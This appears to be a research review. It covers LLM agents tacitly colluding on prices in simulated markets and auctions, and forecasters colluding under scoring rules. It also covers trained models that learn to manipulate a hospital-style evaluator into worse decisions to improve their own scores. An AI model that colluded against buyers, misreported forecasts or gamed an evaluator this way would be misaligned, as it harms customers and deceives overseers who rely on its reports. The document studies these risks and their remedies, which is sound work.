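Fish and colleagues placed two LLM agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each market ran for 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received its instructions, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. The model has no memory between rounds, so the agent also received two short files of plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It then rewrote the files and set a price.

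The prompt did not give the demand formula, mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers first tested five models in a market with a single seller, reasoning that a model that cannot price well alone would be of little use against a rival. Only a 2023 version of GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. In a follow-up test, GPT-4 found the price in all 12 runs with the notes and in 6 of 12 without them.

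Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions for the two-seller markets. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and stated that a seller that charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They ran each version in 21 markets.

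Prices ended above the competitive level under both wordings. With the second wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the first wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra fact in the second wording does not explain the difference, because when the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20.

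A later test kept the second wording but also told the agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 instead of 1.689. Fish and colleagues treat this as a sign that the high prices are robust, since rational sellers should compete harder when they discount the future. But the instruction did not say how much to discount. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers early profit, and collusion in this market is possible above about 0.40, so the theory does not clearly predict lower prices.

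The main results also held when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and when the two sellers used different wordings. In the last case, though, the agent with the second wording charged less than its rival and earned more.

### Price wars in the agents' notes

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause of the high prices in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents given the first wording, which produced higher prices.

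This is only a correlation, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price. To test for a causal effect, the researchers reset a market to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and compared the agent's next price with the one it had originally set. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

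The plans therefore raise prices, but only modestly. The rise of 0.039 is about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and agents with the second wording were already pricing about halfway between the two. Explicit mentions of price wars are rare, at fewer than three sentences in a thousand. Fish and colleagues found a smaller effect among agents with the first wording (0.020, compared with 0.058), and suggest that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing it down.

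The prices offer weaker evidence of retaliation. With the first wording, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed, on average, by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, and an agent's own price changes tended to persist. With the second wording, the response was about a fifth as large and barely distinguishable from zero. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues responded far more sharply to a forced cut. These average responses also cannot show whether a seller would have earned more by undercutting, which the audit of Q-learners could.

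### Quantities and auctions

Firms can also collude by dividing a market. Lee describes an early experiment by Lin and co-authors (2024) in which agents using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 took part in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each agent sold two goods and had a cost advantage in one. Without exchanging messages, each agent stopped selling the good its rival could make more cheaply, which left each good with a single seller.

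Some specialisation would happen under competition too, because a firm with higher costs in a market produces less there. It becomes collusive when a firm stays out of a market where it could still make a profit, in return for the other firm staying out of a different one.

Fish and colleagues extended their experiment to first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. Competition should push their bids up to v and leave them no profit. If both bid almost nothing and split the wins, each would earn v/2 per round on average.

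The researchers again compared two wordings. One reminded the agent that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profit when it wins, and the other that higher bids win more often. Both reminders are true, and neither mentions the other bidder. With the first, the agents often bid well below v and earned 0.115v each, which together is about 23 percent of the maximum joint profit. With the second, they bid almost v and earned 0.006v each. The wording changed how far prices rose in the pricing markets, but in the auctions it determined whether the auctioneer lost significant revenue. There were only 12 auction runs for each wording.

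### Sellers that differ in patience and data

In these experiments the competing sellers mostly used the same model with the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether high prices survive when sellers differ. They began with a model of two sellers that follow a grim trigger. A seller will not cheat if its discount factor satisfies

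δ ≥ g / (g + ρL),

where g is the gain from cheating for one round, L is the profit it loses in each round of punishment, and ρ is the probability that the rival detects the cheating. In the two-seller example from the first section, g and L are both 50, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). The threshold is 1/2 if the rival always notices a price cut and 2/3 if it notices half of them. Both sellers have to meet their own threshold, so one impatient seller, or one that cannot see its rival's prices, is enough to prevent collusion.

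The researchers then tested these predictions with agents based on an open-source DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They stated each agent's discount factor in its prompt and ran ten markets per condition, each for up to 1,000 rounds. A market counted as settled once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at a price of 1.80, which is 22 percent above the competitive price. Two agents that cared only about the current round (δ = 0) settled at the competitive price. When one agent was patient and the other cared only about the current round, they settled at 1.62, or 10 percent above the competitive price. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, they settled 7 percent above it.

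Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but their evidence also fits another explanation. The mixed pair's price lift of 10 percent is close to the average of the patient pair's 22 percent and the impatient pair's zero, so the lower price may come from having an impatient seller rather than from the difference between the two. The result on data has the same problem, because the researchers did not run a market in which neither seller could see the other's prices. Prices there might have been just as low, or lower.

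Prices never settled when an LLM agent was paired with a Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues first trained the Q-learners against each other and then matched each with an LLM agent for 1,000 rounds. The LLM agent held its price steady for long periods while the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the LLM agent eventually lowered its price. By the last round, the lower of the two prices was 2 percent above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 percent above it if the Q-learner was still learning. This is consistent with the audit's finding that Q-learners' strategies are specific to the partner they trained with. The 8 percent is slightly more than the lift in the markets with unequal data, so a market can be as expensive for buyers when prices never settle as when they do.

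### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents and reported lifts of 36, 11 and 3 percent. They measured all of these against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. That price falls as sellers join, to 1.33 with four according to Lee, who used the same demand formula. Solving the formula for each number of sellers gives the following picture:

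| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price the agents reached | Lift over competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Three agents reached the monopoly price and two did not, possibly because the monopoly price with three sellers is a round number that agents could easily converge on. Four sellers raised the price by as much as two did, although this covered a smaller share of the distance to the monopoly price. The markets with five sellers never settled, and 1.51 is the lowest price in the last round, so the average was higher. Adding sellers beyond three does seem to weaken collusion, and four took 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two. But five agents were still some way from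 competing fully.

### Sellers that share a model

Another reason to expect variety to help buyers is that sellers using the same model may be coordinated from the start. Human managers have to find a common price by trial and error. Suppose each of two sellers asks an adviser for an opening price, and an adviser recommends a high price half the time. Both sellers open high in a quarter of cases if their advisers are independent, but in half of cases if they share an adviser that gives both the same answer, even though neither has learned anything about the other. Sellers who share an adviser are also likely to respond in the same way to whatever happens next.

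Rivals could end up using the same model without planning to. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT already offers several that help with pricing, so competing shops might share instructions as well as a model.

Lee tested how four-seller markets change when sellers share a model. The study used the cheapest model from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee gave the models a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt wording and a 20-round history, and ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of models. The table shows eight of the combinations.

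| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Markets that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

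The opening prices support the idea of a shared starting point. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. But a shared starting point does not guarantee a profitable price. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. The GPT sellers also shared a model, but their prices drifted for all 200 rounds, mostly to between 2.8 and 3.2. Their profit gain was negative because these prices were too high even for a monopolist, and buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

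Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Averaged over all combinations, the profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude. Lee also reports that in a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model in a Cournot market.

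Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly more competitive than the average for single-model markets, and that result was not significant on Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons. That market also included a GPT seller, and only 11 of 100 markets with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. The lower prices could therefore be due as much to one erratic seller as to the mix of models. It is plausible that sharing a model helps sellers coordinate, and the identical opening prices are direct evidence for part of this idea, but which models were in the market mattered more than whether they were the same.

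### Who raises the price and who profits

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised prices, but DeepSeek gained most. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and its prices stopped falling at a higher level than the other models', so markets that included it tended to settle higher. The other models then charged slightly less than Gemini. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 0.87. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

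Economists have long described this pattern among human firms as price leadership. The leader keeps the price up and loses customers to followers that price just below it. Lee notes that this matters for investigators trying to establish liability, because the firm that raised the price would have gained relatively little from doing so, and the largest gain might have gone to a firm that never raised its price.

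The gap persisted because the leaders seldom responded to it. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had newly undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that prices stayed high mainly because sellers feared retaliation. If all four charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts to 1.50 raises its profit in that round from 0.20 to 0.34. Most of these agents passed up such gains even though their rivals rarely punished small cuts. They look more like the Q-learners that had failed to find a profitable deviation than like sellers deterred by a threat. However, Lee counted undercuts of as little as one cent, and a deep cut might have drawn a stronger response.

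### What the agents can see

The same model can also produce opposite results depending on how a firm connects it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements in a market for identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every customer. In the first, the agent set one price each round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. In the second, it read only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose the probabilities a program used to draw its prices. A firm might prefer the second arrangement because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

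Two agents with the full history kept prices high and left buyers 15 percent of the total surplus (the combined benefit that buyers and sellers get from trade). Two agents with summaries moved close to the competitive price, and buyers kept 95 percent.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products to find out which difference mattered. Having the agent choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the distance from the competitive price. With all the changes together, prices were 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version had five runs, and the results varied widely between them, but the pattern fits what Keppo and colleagues found with unequal data and what Conjeaud and colleagues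 found with averaged prices.

Hiding rivals' prices may do less to prevent collusion when the sellers are set up differently. In one market, the first agent saw the full history, while the second saw only a summary and used it to choose probabilities each round. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, the first stayed at the price ceiling of 0.36. The second matched that price in two thirds of the last 100 rounds, charged slightly less in the others, and took 66 percent of the profit. When the researchers hid the rival's prices, the second agent still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices then moved in repeated cycles and averaged 0.26, well above the competitive range, which ended at about 0.13. The second agent took 71 percent of the profit.

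Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", because one agent keeps its price high and the other undercuts it to win customers. It resembles how Gemini and DeepSeek interacted in Lee's markets. However, each of these mixed cases is a single run, and the roles varied. In other pairings, the agent with the full history took most of the profit. A market of four full-history agents reached the price ceiling, while one with three fluctuated, so adding a seller did not lower prices in these runs.

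Firms may have reasons to adopt LLM agents even where the agents do not raise prices. The agents that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of total profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still exploring. Agents that keep prices high are easy to exploit. One algorithm that could calculate what every price would have earned priced a step or two below an agent that saw the full history, and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. LLM agents may therefore be less able to keep prices high in markets where some firms use such algorithms.

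### Do stronger models collude more?

The evidence on whether more capable models collude more is mixed. Some competence is necessary, since several early models could not find the best price even without a rival. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, set to a high level of reasoning. With the first prompt wording, its prices averaged 1.79 and its profit gain was about 0.43. It still charged well above the competitive price, but it earned less than GPT-4, whose profits with the same wording were close to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2's average price was above the median and its average profit was below the median, which suggests that prices in a few markets rose so high that they reduced profits.

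Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. Prices settled at 1.78, almost the same as with two of the larger models, but only after 458 rounds. The larger model set a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one came to follow it. Unequal size did not prevent collusion, but the researchers did not test two smaller models together, so it is unclear whether larger models collude more.

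Reasoning had a mixed effect in Bichler and colleagues' single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra. Without reasoning, two agents stayed at the price ceiling and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price fell only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, but one agent took 96 percent of the profit. Better reasoning may help an agent work out more quickly both why to keep the price high and how to profit from a rival that does. Lee's four models were all inexpensive and used little or no reasoning, yet their profit gains ranged from 0.79 to below zero, so differences between providers can easily outweigh differences in model strength.

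### From simulated markets to real shops

The experiments show that off-the-shelf models given ordinary instructions can quickly reach high prices without exchanging messages, but not how often this happens in practice. Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for there to be much public data. Known cases include Delta, which has announced that it uses generative AI to help set some domestic fares, and Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop, but neither is evidence of collusion.

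Real markets differ from the simulated ones in ways that could push prices up or down. Almost all the simulations have a handful of sellers with one product each, constant costs and no new entrants. Among Q-learners, the arrival of new sellers disrupted collusion. Some commercial systems prepare price changes for a person to approve, as Bichler and colleagues mention, and that person might reject a price that looks too high or too low. But real agents may also be able to send each other messages. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models that could communicate did so to collude.

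The results also come from particular combinations of model, wording and data, and a small change in any of these can change prices substantially. A firm that tests one combination learns little about another, and it cannot rely on the model's own description of what it will do. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude. The reply was that it would not, and that such collusion was illegal and unethical. That reply came from GPT-4, an earlier version of which had kept prices high in their experiment.

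## Can forecasters paid for accuracy still collude?

Sellers can gain from collusion because each one's profit depends on the others' prices. An evaluator can make each forecaster's pay independent of the others' forecasts by comparing its forecast only with what later happens. Forecasters paid this way can still earn more as a group by misreporting if they disagree and can share the proceeds.

Most of the results below come from proofs rather than experiments, so they are firmer than those of the pricing simulations, but they rest on strict assumptions about what the forecasters know and want. They also assume that the outcome eventually becomes known, which is often untrue when agents rate one another's work.

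### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose an evaluator asks a forecaster for the probability of rain tomorrow and pays it an amount equal to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.6, it expects to earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by reporting honestly and 0.60 by claiming that rain is certain. This payment rule therefore encourages exaggeration.

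A proper scoring rule is a payment that a single forecaster maximises, in expectation, by reporting its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster that reports the probability r receives

1 − (1 − r)² if it rains, and

1 − r² if it stays dry.

If its true belief is p, it expects to receive

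1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. Misreporting by 0.2, for example, costs the forecaster 0.04 in expectation.

### A gain whatever the weather

*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three forecasters believe the chance of rain is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. They all report the average, 0.4, instead of their own beliefs.

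| Belief | Honest report, rain | Honest report, dry | Reporting 0.4, rain | Reporting 0.4, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Total | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.92 | 2.52 |

Together the forecasters earn 0.08 more whether or not it rains. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) call such a riskless gain "arbitrage."

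The forecasters need side payments to make this work. Without them, the forecasters at 0.2 and 0.6 would each expect to lose 0.04 by misreporting. If it rains, the forecaster at 0.2 gains 0.28 by misreporting and the one at 0.6 loses 0.20. If it stays dry, the forecaster at 0.6 gains 0.20 and the one at 0.2 loses 0.12. In either case, the gainer can compensate the other and leave 0.08 for the three to share.

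But once the outcome is known, the forecaster that owes money would rather keep it. The three forecasters must therefore make a binding agreement in advance or expect to deal with each other again, much like the sellers in the first section. Agents that a developer trains on their combined reward wouldn't need side payments.

### Why disagreement pays

For a given outcome, the quadratic score is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as the report approaches the right answer. When it rains, moving a report from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.28 to the score, while moving one from 0.6 to 0.4 subtracts 0.20. With any concave score, the average report scores higher than the average of the separate scores, so any group that disagrees can raise its total score by having everyone report the group's average.

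Under the quadratic rule, the group's gain is the sum of the squared distances between the members' beliefs and their average, here 0.04 + 0 + 0.04. Chun and Shachter point out that two forecasters at 0.2 and 0.8 therefore gain nine times as much as two at 0.4 and 0.6. Forecasters that agree gain nothing, so several copies of one language model might gain little from this kind of collusion, though they would also add little to each other's forecasts.

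French had shown in 1985 that all concave scoring rules have this weakness. Chun and Shachter extended the result to every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, including rules that aren't concave. Each report earns one payment if it rains and another if it stays dry. The members look for a common report, q, for which the gap between the two payments equals the average gap under their honest reports. Switching to q then changes their total payment by the same amount in both outcomes. Because the rule is strictly proper, a forecaster that believed q would expect to earn more from reporting q than from any other report. Under that belief, the switch therefore raises the members' expected total. Since the change is the same in both outcomes, they earn more whether or not it rains.

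The common report can differ from the simple average. Under another well-known rule, the spherical rule, two forecasters whose honest forecasts are 0.1 and 0.4 always raise their combined score by both reporting 0.275, but not always by both reporting the average, 0.25.

### What the evaluator loses

The average report in the example is 0.4 whether or not the forecasters collude. If they collude, an evaluator that wants only this average still gets it but pays 0.08 more.

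Most evaluators want more than that. If all three forecasters report 0.4, the evaluator sees a consensus that doesn't exist, and may trust it too much or see no need to consult anyone else. The evaluator can't give extra weight to a forecaster it trusts, because it doesn't know what that forecaster believes. It also can't learn who is accurate, because all three receive the same score. Even the average belief can't be reliably inferred from the shared report, because any shared number between about 0.38 and 0.43 would have raised the group's total in both outcomes.

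Forecasters may collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, submits their average on everyone's behalf, and pays each forecaster what its honest report would have earned. The portal keeps the rest of what the average earns. This guarantees it a profit whenever its users disagree, and it needs no information about the event.

Some forecasting projects also give people an opportunity to collude deliberately. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, had forecasters discuss questions in small groups. Freeman and colleagues mention that such discussion can improve accuracy by spreading information, so preventing it could make forecasts less accurate.

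### Paying forecasters relative to one another

An evaluator might try to prevent collusion by making forecasters compete. Under a competitive scoring rule, each forecaster is paid its own score minus the average score of all the forecasters. The payments add up to zero, so forecasters can't increase their total payment by coordinating their reports.

Chun and Shachter prove that a smaller coalition can still gain at the expense of outsiders whenever its members disagree. With c members among n equally weighted forecasters, the gain is (1 − c/n) times what it would be if the evaluator scored everyone separately. Suppose a fourth forecaster joins the three in the example and reports honestly. The three still gain by all reporting 0.4, but they gain 0.02 instead of 0.08, and the fourth forecaster loses 0.02. In a large group, the coalition's total gain is greatest when it contains half of the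 forecasters. Honest forecasters may leave if they keep losing money this way.

In market scoring rules, which Hanson developed for prediction markets, forecasters report in turn, and each earns the score of its own report minus the score of the previous one. Chun and Shachter show that a coalition can make a riskless gain under these rules too, but their result requires two conditions that they acknowledge are rather strong. An outsider must report immediately before each member, and the outsiders' reports must not depend on what the members report. If two members report one after the other, the first member's score cancels out of the coalition's total, and averaging their beliefs no longer guarantees a gain. The second condition would fail in a real market because outsiders would react to the reports they see.

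### Two partial repairs

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could rule out arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close to finding one. Their rule pays forecaster i

(R − n/2)^k + k(x − rᵢ)(R − n/2)^(k−1),

where R is the sum of all n reports, rᵢ is the forecaster's own report, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and k is an even number that the evaluator chooses. Under this rule, a coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports, so hiding a disagreement behind the average earns nothing. The members could still try to change the sum. To make that unprofitable, the evaluator must keep every report between ε and 1 − ε, for some small ε, and choose

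k > (n + 2)/(2ε).

Raising the sum then increases the coalition's payment if the event happens but reduces it if the event doesn't, so no change is profitable in both cases.

Limiting the range of reports is a mild restriction, since the prediction market PredictIt already allows trades only between 1 and 99 cents. The size of the payments is a much bigger problem. With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. At PredictIt's limits, k would have to exceed 350. The evaluator could divide all the payments by a huge number, but forecasters whose reports average about one half would then earn almost nothing whatever they reported, so they would have little reason to think carefully.

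The researchers' second approach gives up strict properness. The simplest rule of this kind pays a forecaster 1 if it gave the true outcome a probability above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A coalition that moves more of its members above 0.5 for rain earns less if the day is dry, so it cannot gain in both cases. But a forecaster that believes the chance of rain is 0.6 earns just as much by reporting 0.99. Freeman and colleagues prove that, among proper rules that score each forecaster separately and in the same way, only those with at most two possible sets of payments prevent arbitrage.

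The evaluator could also pay every forecaster the score of the median report. A coalition can change this payment only by moving the median, which lowers the payment in at least one outcome. Reporting honestly is never worse for a forecaster than misreporting, and it is strictly better when the forecaster's own report is the median. However, this rule pays the best and worst forecasters the same amount.

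Freeman and colleagues combine two payment rules. They pay each forecaster mostly according to which side of one half the report falls on, and add a small fraction of the median report's score. This separates good forecasters from bad ones and still prevents arbitrage, but gives forecasters only a weak incentive to report a precise number. The fraction must be small because, if both parts had full weight, forecasters could collude to earn more whether or not it rains. Three forecasters reporting 1, 1 and 0 would earn 5 in total if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, while if all three reported 0.5, they would earn 5.25 and 2.25.

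### A strictly proper rule without riskless gains

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, settled the question by finding a strictly proper rule that prevents arbitrage by coalitions of any size, with no limits on the reports. For a yes-or-no event, forecaster i receives

s(rᵢ) − (n − 1)² × s(average of the others' reports) + α × (average probability the others gave to what happened).

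Here s is the quadratic score with its penalty doubled, and α is any number that is negative or at least 4(n − 1)². A forecaster cannot affect the second and third terms, so it still does best by reporting its own belief.

The second term removes the gain from averaging. If the three forecasters at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 all report 0.4, their own scores rise by 0.16 in total. The deductions also rise by 0.16, because the average of the others' reports becomes more accurate. In general, a coalition's total from the first two terms depends only on the sum of its reports. With the third term, changing this sum reduces the coalition's payment in at least one outcome.

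This rules out gains that are certain, but forecasters might still collude for gains they only expect. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an example in which three forecasters are all certain that it will rain, and α is slightly below zero. Each earns about 6 more if they all report that it will certainly stay dry than if they all tell the truth. Each loses a little through its own false report, but gains far more because the other two are wrong. This isn't arbitrage, since they would do worse than honest forecasters if it did stay dry, but all three are certain that it won't.

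A forecaster that breaks the agreement by telling the truth while the other two lie earns another 2. As with the sellers, repetition can remove this temptation. If everyone reports honestly after a breach, each loses about 6 in every later round, so the agreement can last if δ ≥ 2/(2 + 6), or 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the two sellers in the first section. Over many such questions, this rule could make collusion easier to sustain, even though it removes every riskless gain.

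Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether a strictly proper rule could also rule out these expected gains, and the thesis listed the question as open in March 2024. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to answer it by pairing forecasters at random and paying each its own score minus its partner's. Two colluders paired with each other gain nothing, because their payments cancel, but Edwards's proof covers only this case. If forecasters at 0.2 and 0.6 both report 0.4 and are each paired with an outsider, together they gain 0.08 whether or not it rains. Averaged over all possible pairings, a forecaster's payment is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. This is essentially the competitive rule that Chun and Shachter had already shown to be vulnerable, so the question appears to remain open.

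### When forecasts influence a decision

Evaluators often use forecasts to choose between actions, which gives a forecaster another reason to mislead. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and 20 percent with it. A program that maximizes its score predicts exactly 70 percent, because the patient then gets no extra care and the prediction is fairly close to the true risk of 90 percent.

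The hospital could ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, and score only the one for the action it takes. The program can predict a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a higher risk with it, so the hospital withholds the care. The program then earns a better score than it would have if the hospital had given the care and reduced the risk to 20 percent, because an outcome with a 90 percent risk is easier to predict.

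A smaller example, which Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, shows the size of the incentive. One action has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome and another has a 0.25 chance. The evaluator pays the forecaster the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster is honest, the evaluator takes the better action and the forecaster expects a payment of −0.69. If it claims the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the evaluator takes the worse one and the forecaster expects −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure the evaluator takes the action it prefers.

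Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and pays each its own score minus the average score of the others, counting only predictions about the action taken. The evaluator relies on the most favourable prediction for each action, then chooses the action that looks best.

If both forecasters in the small example are honest, both earn zero. If one claims that the better action has a 0.2 chance of success, the evaluator relies on the other's honest prediction of 0.5 and still takes that action. The liar expects to lose 0.22 to its competitor. If both tell the same lie, the evaluator takes the worse action and both still earn zero, but either one could gain 0.22 by telling the truth instead. Similarly, if one forecaster makes a bad action sound better than it is, its competitor can profit by predicting that action's results accurately.

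Hudson's main theorem is that when two or more forecasters all know the true probabilities, the evaluator takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. The forecasters also report honestly about that action, though they may gain nothing by being honest about the others. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form can create the incentive, apart from additions that a forecaster cannot influence.

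Patience doesn't help these forecasters collude. Together they can never earn more than zero, and each can secure at least zero by being honest, so the threat of future losses can't sustain a joint lie. This argument covers only the evaluator's payments. If careful forecasting takes effort, both would be better off doing less of it, and saving that effort could give them a reason to collude.

### What the training experiments tested

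Hudson also trained neural networks under this rule in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities. A simulated evaluator with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best given the predictions. Hudson deliberately made manipulation easy to learn by letting each model learn how its predictions affected that choice.

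Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the evaluator towards predictable actions. Their predictions for the actions taken ended up the most accurate, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The evaluator's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the evaluator's results kept improving. These differences were statistically significant.

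In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training reduced the manipulation. In one version, a model competed against an identical copy of its own predictions. This worked about as well as preventing the model from learning through its effect on the evaluator's choice. Another version switched off random parts of the network to produce two slightly different predictions. It reduced manipulation faster and by more, but its advantage over the identical-copy version was not statistically significant. The main findings held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two forecasters, or had the evaluator average the predictions.

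The experiments support the claim that zero-sum scores discourage manipulation, but they hardly test collusion. The competitors were versions of a single network, and each training step treated the opponent's prediction as fixed, so the model could not learn that helping its opponent might later improve its own score. A harder test would use separately trained agents with their own information and a memory of past rounds.

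### When forecasters know different things

Hudson's theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, which removes the disagreement that coalitions profit from. If all forecasters share the same beliefs and those outside a coalition are honest, its members cannot expect to beat the outsiders by misreporting. Without shared beliefs, Hudson's rule has the weakness that Chun and Shachter found, because it differs from their competitive rule only by a constant factor. If the three forecasters with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 collude against one honest outsider, the coalition gains about 0.027 whatever happens, and the outsider loses the same amount.

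Differences in forecasters' beliefs can also mislead the evaluator when nobody colludes. Suppose two forecasters both know that action A succeeds with probability 0.6. The first knows that action B succeeds with probability 0.5, but the second wrongly believes this probability is 0.2. If both report honestly, the evaluator chooses A and both earn zero. The first would prefer the evaluator to choose B, because it knows more than the second about B. By reporting 0.61 for B, it gets B chosen and, under the quadratic rule, expects to win about 0.08 from its competitor. The evaluator's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The second forecaster has no reason to object, because it also expects to win. If it knew that its competitor was better informed, it might change its own report, so the harm depends on what the forecasters know about each other.

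Hudson names differences in information between forecasters as a priority for future theory, but considers them less worrying when both forecasters are part of the same model. Sharing a model would reduce disagreement, but also the value of asking two forecasters. Some versions of the scheme are especially sensitive to differences in information. In one, the evaluator chooses an action on which the forecasters' predictions differ whenever there is one, which gives them a reason to be honest about every action. If the predictions contain even slight errors, the evaluator chooses an action without regard to its preferences.

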